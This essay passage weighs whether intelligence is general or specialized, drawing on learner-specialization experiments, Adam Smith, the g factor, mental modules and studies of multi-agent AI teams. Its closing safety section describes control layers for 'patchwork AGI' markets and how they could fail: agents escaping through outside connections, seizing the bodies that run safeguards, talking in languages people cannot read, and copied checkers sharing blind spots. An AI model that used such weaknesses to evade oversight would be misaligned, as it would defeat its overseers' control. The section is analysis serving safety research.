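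Learners that couldn't retrain would be more informative. To look for them, a researcher could train copies of one learner in competition until they specialize, and then remove every specialist in one regime. The researcher would then give one survivor and one untrained copy as much practice in that regime as a removed specialist had received, and record how well each learned it and how much of its old specialty the survivor lost. Finally, the researcher would test both on regimes that no copy had worked in, each less like the original regimes than the one before.

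| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The survivor learns the vacated regime and keeps its old specialty | Its skills were narrow, but its capacity wasn't |
| The survivor learns the vacated regime but loses its old specialty | It can learn either one but can't hold both |
| The fresh copy learns the vacated regime and the survivor can't | Specializing reduced what the survivor could learn |
| Neither learns a regime that no copy ever worked in, though another kind of learner can | The original capacity was limited |

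The unfamiliar regimes are needed because the specialists that left were also copies of the original learner, so their success already shows that it could learn the regime they left. If learning slowed drastically as regimes became less familiar, that would favor LeCun's view of that kind of learner, while a gentle slowdown would favor Hassabis's.

For Li's learners, we can deduce part of the result from the algorithm. A specialist in rising markets that has never won in a volatile one still has its initial flat beliefs about volatile markets. With the same practice, it would learn about them exactly as a fresh copy would and forget nothing about rising markets. The overspecialized census learner described earlier also recovered after only 50 examples of rivals' predictions.

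Honeybees provide a natural version of the test. Workers usually nurse larvae when young and forage when older, but if a colony loses its nurses, some foragers go back to nursing. A worker's current specialty is therefore a poor guide to what it can do.

### The philosopher and the street porter

Human societies divide labor more finely than any bee colony. Adam Smith argued in 1776 that differences in talent between people in different professions are often less a cause of the division of labor than a result of it (*The Wealth of Nations*, "Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour").

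Smith gives the example of a philosopher and a street porter. He writes that they were perhaps very much alike for the first six or eight years of their lives, and that neither their parents nor their playmates could see any remarkable difference. Then they took up different occupations, and the difference in their talents widened until the philosopher, out of vanity, would admit hardly any resemblance.

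In Smith's account, as in Li's, a small initial difference grows with practice, but Smith attributes this to trade rather than competition. In a tribe of hunters, someone who is a little better than the others at making bows trades the bows for venison and finds that he gets more meat this way than by hunting. Without trade, Smith argues, everyone would have to do the same work, and no great difference in talent could arise.

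Even identical people can gain by specializing and trading. Suppose two people each spend half the year making bows and half hunting, and each ends up with 5 bows and 5 deer. If working at one job all year doubles a person's hourly output, one can make 20 bows while the other catches 20 deer. After swapping half, each has 10 bows and 10 deer. Without trade, the bow maker would have 20 bows and no food.

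Li's learners can't trade with each other as people do. A learner that loses in rising markets can't buy forecasts from the winner, so it gains nothing from the winner's skill. Human specialization is therefore weak evidence for Li's mechanism, even though the two kinds of specialization can look alike.

Smith also writes that a philosopher and a porter are by nature not half as different as a mastiff and a greyhound. Yet the mastiff gets no benefit from the greyhound's speed, because dogs don't trade. Large differences in natural ability therefore don't by themselves produce a division of labor, and people can divide labor very finely despite being naturally similar.

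Smith offers observations of childhood rather than measurements, and he probably overstated his case. Edwin Cannan, who edited the 1904 edition, complains in a note that Smith partly ignores and partly denies an obvious advantage of dividing labor, that people can do work suited to their age, size and strength. But Smith's argument doesn't require people to be equal. It shows that they would specialize even if they were, so the fact that someone works as a porter doesn't show that he could never have learned philosophy.

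However, occupations can't settle the dispute with LeCun, because every occupation is something that at least some humans can learn. If there are useful tasks that no human can learn, a survey of what people do would not include them.

### The general factor and mental modules

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* describes this as one of the most replicated findings in psychology. Charles Spearman, who discovered it, attributed it to a single general factor, *g*. Later researchers added narrower factors, such as reasoning with new material and accumulated knowledge, but these also correlate with one another, so *g* remains as a general factor above them.

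According to *A Modular Mind?*, *g* accounts for about 40 percent of the variance in people's scores, and studies of mice have found a similar factor that accounts for 23 to 44 percent. With twelve tests, 40 percent corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.35 between tests. The leading component in the twelve AI benchmarks discussed earlier accounted for much more, 79 percent, but the models tested differed greatly in age and size.

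The general factor describes differences between individuals, not the range of what any individual can do, so it offers less support for Hassabis than it seems to. If everyone had the same very wide range of abilities, scores wouldn't vary and there would be no general factor. Conversely, a group of computers that can only play chess would produce a strong general factor on tests of openings, middlegames and endgames if some were faster than others, because the faster ones would do better on all three.

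A general factor doesn't even require a general ability. Suppose there are three unrelated mental processes, and each of three tests uses two of them equally:

| | Process A | Process B | Process C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Test 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test 3 | Yes | No | Yes |

Every pair of tests shares one process, so each pair correlates at 0.50 if the processes vary equally. The first principal component then accounts for 67 percent of the variance, although no process contributes to all three tests. Process overlap theory explains *g* in broadly this way, whereas Spearman thought *g* reflected a kind of mental energy.

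Other psychologists think the mind consists mostly of modules, subsystems that each evolved to solve one kind of problem. *Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science* quotes John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who compare the mind to "a confederation of hundreds or thousands of functionally dedicated computers". Another common comparison is to a Swiss army knife.

Tooby and Cosmides's side makes two main theoretical arguments. The first, from Donald Symons, is that there can be no general problem solver because there is no such thing as a general problem. This resembles the No Free Lunch argument and has the same weakness, since a solver can suit a very wide set of problems without suiting all of them. The second is that a purely general mechanism would have to consider every conceivable action before acting, so it would never finish choosing. That is a good argument against a mind with no built-in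 preferences, but a mind could have a few broad preferences instead of thousands of dedicated modules.

There is also direct evidence for modules. Some abilities develop unusually early, and brain damage can destroy one ability while leaving others intact. The general factor doesn't explain this selective damage, but scores on different tests correlate, which a mind made entirely of independent modules wouldn't explain.

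But when brain damage removes one ability and spares others, that doesn't show that the damaged part evolved for the lost ability. After a stroke, some people can't read but can still write and speak. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, far too recent for evolution to have produced a part of the brain just for reading. That part must have specialized through learning, much as the philosopher and the porter did.

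*Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* suggests that selection can produce a module when the same problem keeps recurring. If birds that store food inefficiently die every winter, the survivors will tend to have good memories for hiding places. A more general ability better explains innovation, which means dealing with new problems. Species that rank high on one cognitive measure also tend to rank high on others, which suggests few trade-offs between those abilities. That is a problem for Goldfeder and colleagues' use of biology, in which doing better in one niche often means doing worse in another.

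LeCun's side can accept the general factor, because psychologists choose tests that people can take. Hassabis can accept modules, because specialized parts can make up a general whole. A mind with ten modules could do 120 tasks if each task required a different combination of three. Neither the general factor nor the existence of modules measures how well people learn something unlike anything they or their ancestors have done.

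### Can a group be general when its members are not?

Perhaps we should look for generality in the group rather than the individual. A city's residents can together perform surgery, design bridges and argue court cases at a professional level, even if no single resident can do all three.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, the company Hassabis heads, apply this idea to AI in *Distributional AGI Safety*. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that general intelligence may first appear in a network of AI agents, none of which is general by itself. In their example, several agents produce a financial report. One searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyze trends, and a coordinator assigns the work and writes the summary.

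Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to form because the most advanced models cost too much for most tasks, which creates demand for cheaper specialists. The software around an agent also tends to improve it in one field at the expense of others. Shared communication standards then let agents find and hire one another. The networks could form gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a much better coordinator.

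Humans could also belong to the network. If the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs, such as work that requires hands, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the network as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

A group can also be general because each of its members is. In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), Richard Ngo describes a population of AIs that are each generally intelligent and may start out as copies of one another. Ngo thinks humanity is like this. Humans became a threat to chimpanzees because millions of them accumulated knowledge together, not because any one human was clever enough to take over the world. Ngo's collective and a patchwork of specialists could both do almost anything as a group, so a group's range of abilities doesn't show whether its members are narrow.

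The financial example doesn't clearly show it either, because the agents differ in their tools. A single agent with the search engine, the document reader and the code runner might be able to write the report alone. In that case, the network would have divided access to tools rather than intelligence.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves this point for teams in which every agent uses the same language model. One copy of the model can play all the roles, using each agent's instructions when that agent would have acted. At each step, it receives the same instructions and history as it would in the team, so it is just as likely to produce any given output. The proof assumes that tools behave predictably, that the choice of who acts next depends only on the shared history, and that any randomness is the same in both cases. In tests that included coding, mathematics and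 travel planning, a single agent performed about as well as the team at a lower cost.

Xiaoxiao Li (2026) similarly found, in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, that turning three small teams of agents into single agents changed accuracy by between −2 and +4 percentage points and cut token use by 54 percent. This conversion isn't possible if the agents use different models, keep private information, have opposing goals or need to work independently in parallel. A patchwork of different models could therefore have abilities that none of its members has.

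A single agent can also have too many skills to choose among reliably. When Xiaoxiao Li gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini a list of skills and asked them to pick the right one for a task, they were more than 90 percent accurate with up to 20 skills, but only about 20 percent accurate with 200. Similar skills caused much of the error. With 20 clearly different skills, the models made no mistakes, but their accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percent when half of the 20 were near-duplicates of the others.

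This problem comes from limited capacity, unlike the specialization in the forecasting experiments. Dividing the skills into groups can help. A model could first choose among 14 groups and then among about 14 skills in the chosen group. If it is right 95 percent of the time at each step, it finds the right skill about 90 percent of the time. But a single agent can choose this way, so getting around the limit doesn't require a population of specialists. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle long lists better.

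Whether teams outperform single agents depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports effects ranging from an 81 percent improvement on financial reasoning, which divides easily into parts, to a 70 percent decline on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. Tomašev and colleagues' financial report is thus close to the best case for a team. The scaling study also found that teams help less as the single agent gets better and, as a rule of thumb, stop helping once it succeeds about 45 percent of the time.

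*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested that rule in about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations. Each team had a coordinator, a database agent and a company policy adviser, all running on the same model. With a cap on how much text the team could generate, the team scored 28 percentage points lower than a single agent on average. Without the cap, in the two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team at best matched the single agent and used 5.5 times as many tokens.

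The coordinator in these teams never saw the descriptions of the tools that the database agent used. About three quarters of the coordinator's orders to change the database weren't carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix for this design flaw but didn't run the full experiment with it, so their result is stronger evidence against this team design than against teams in general.

These studies suggest a stricter test for a patchwork AGI. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields. The stricter test should compare each network with its best single member after giving that member the whole network's tools and computing budget. Otherwise, a group of identical generalists would pass just because its members had access to different tools.

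### What a patchwork would mean for safety

Tomašev and colleagues argue that developers who test each agent separately could miss a dangerous ability that appears only when agents work together. They propose four layers of protection: rules for the market where agents trade, minimum safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside regulation.

The market would be partly sealed off from the internet and real financial systems. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading if activity surged. Agents doing high-stakes work would put up a deposit and lose it if they caused harm. An agent that filled a shared database with redundant text would pay a fee. Monitors would look for small groups of agents that had begun to work together as a stable "intelligence core".

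Overseers can see messages between the agents in a patchwork more easily than they can interpret activity inside a neural network. Ngo similarly suggests that a collective may be easier to understand than a single AI because its members need a shared language. But that language need not be one people can read, and Ngo notes that the members could exchange data at very high rates.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge serious weaknesses in their proposal. The market is useful only if it affects the outside world, yet every connection to that world is a possible escape route. People may be unable to check millions of transactions. A powerful company or the agents themselves could also take control of the central bodies that run the safeguards.

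Another weakness is that the agents may be copies of one model, and layers of protection work best when they fail independently. If three independent checkers each miss a harmful action 10 percent of the time, all three miss it only 0.1 percent of the time. If they are copies with the same blind spot, all three could miss it 10 percent of the time. Tomašev and colleagues mention copying mainly as something that helps agents coordinate, but it would also make them more likely to fail at the same time.

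### Specialists that can be copied

Copying also limits what human specialization can tell us about AI. If each profession takes ten years to learn, mastering ten would take a century, so people have to specialize even if they could have learned any one of the ten. Time limits how much a person can learn, but LeCun's claim is about which things a person can learn at all.

Each new doctor also has to start from the beginning, because doctors can pass on what they know only by teaching it. Training a thousand doctors takes 10,000 years of study in total. A company can train a model once and run a thousand copies, each with everything the original learned. The bows and deer calculation doesn't apply to these copies, because a copy that spends all year on legal work doesn't get better at it unless its weights or its notes change.

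The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) suggests that AIs could exchange parts of their weights, as bacteria exchange genes. A useful skill could then spread through the population without each member learning it from scratch, which might make the members more alike. The essay also argues that language models absorb knowledge more evenly across fields than people do, though it is openly speculative and offers no measurements.

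Ngo points out that a collective of separate minds is at a disadvantage because its members have to coordinate through messages, whereas training shapes all the parts of a single AI to work together. For the same reason, he expects doubling the size of one person's brain to add far more intelligence than bringing in a second person to help. However, a collective can reorganize itself far more easily than a brain can.

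When a niche becomes vacant among human specialists, someone has to retrain to fill it, but in a population of copies of a model, the company can start another copy without any of them learning anything. To find out what the model can learn, a researcher would have to follow one copy as it trained for a task missing from the original's training.
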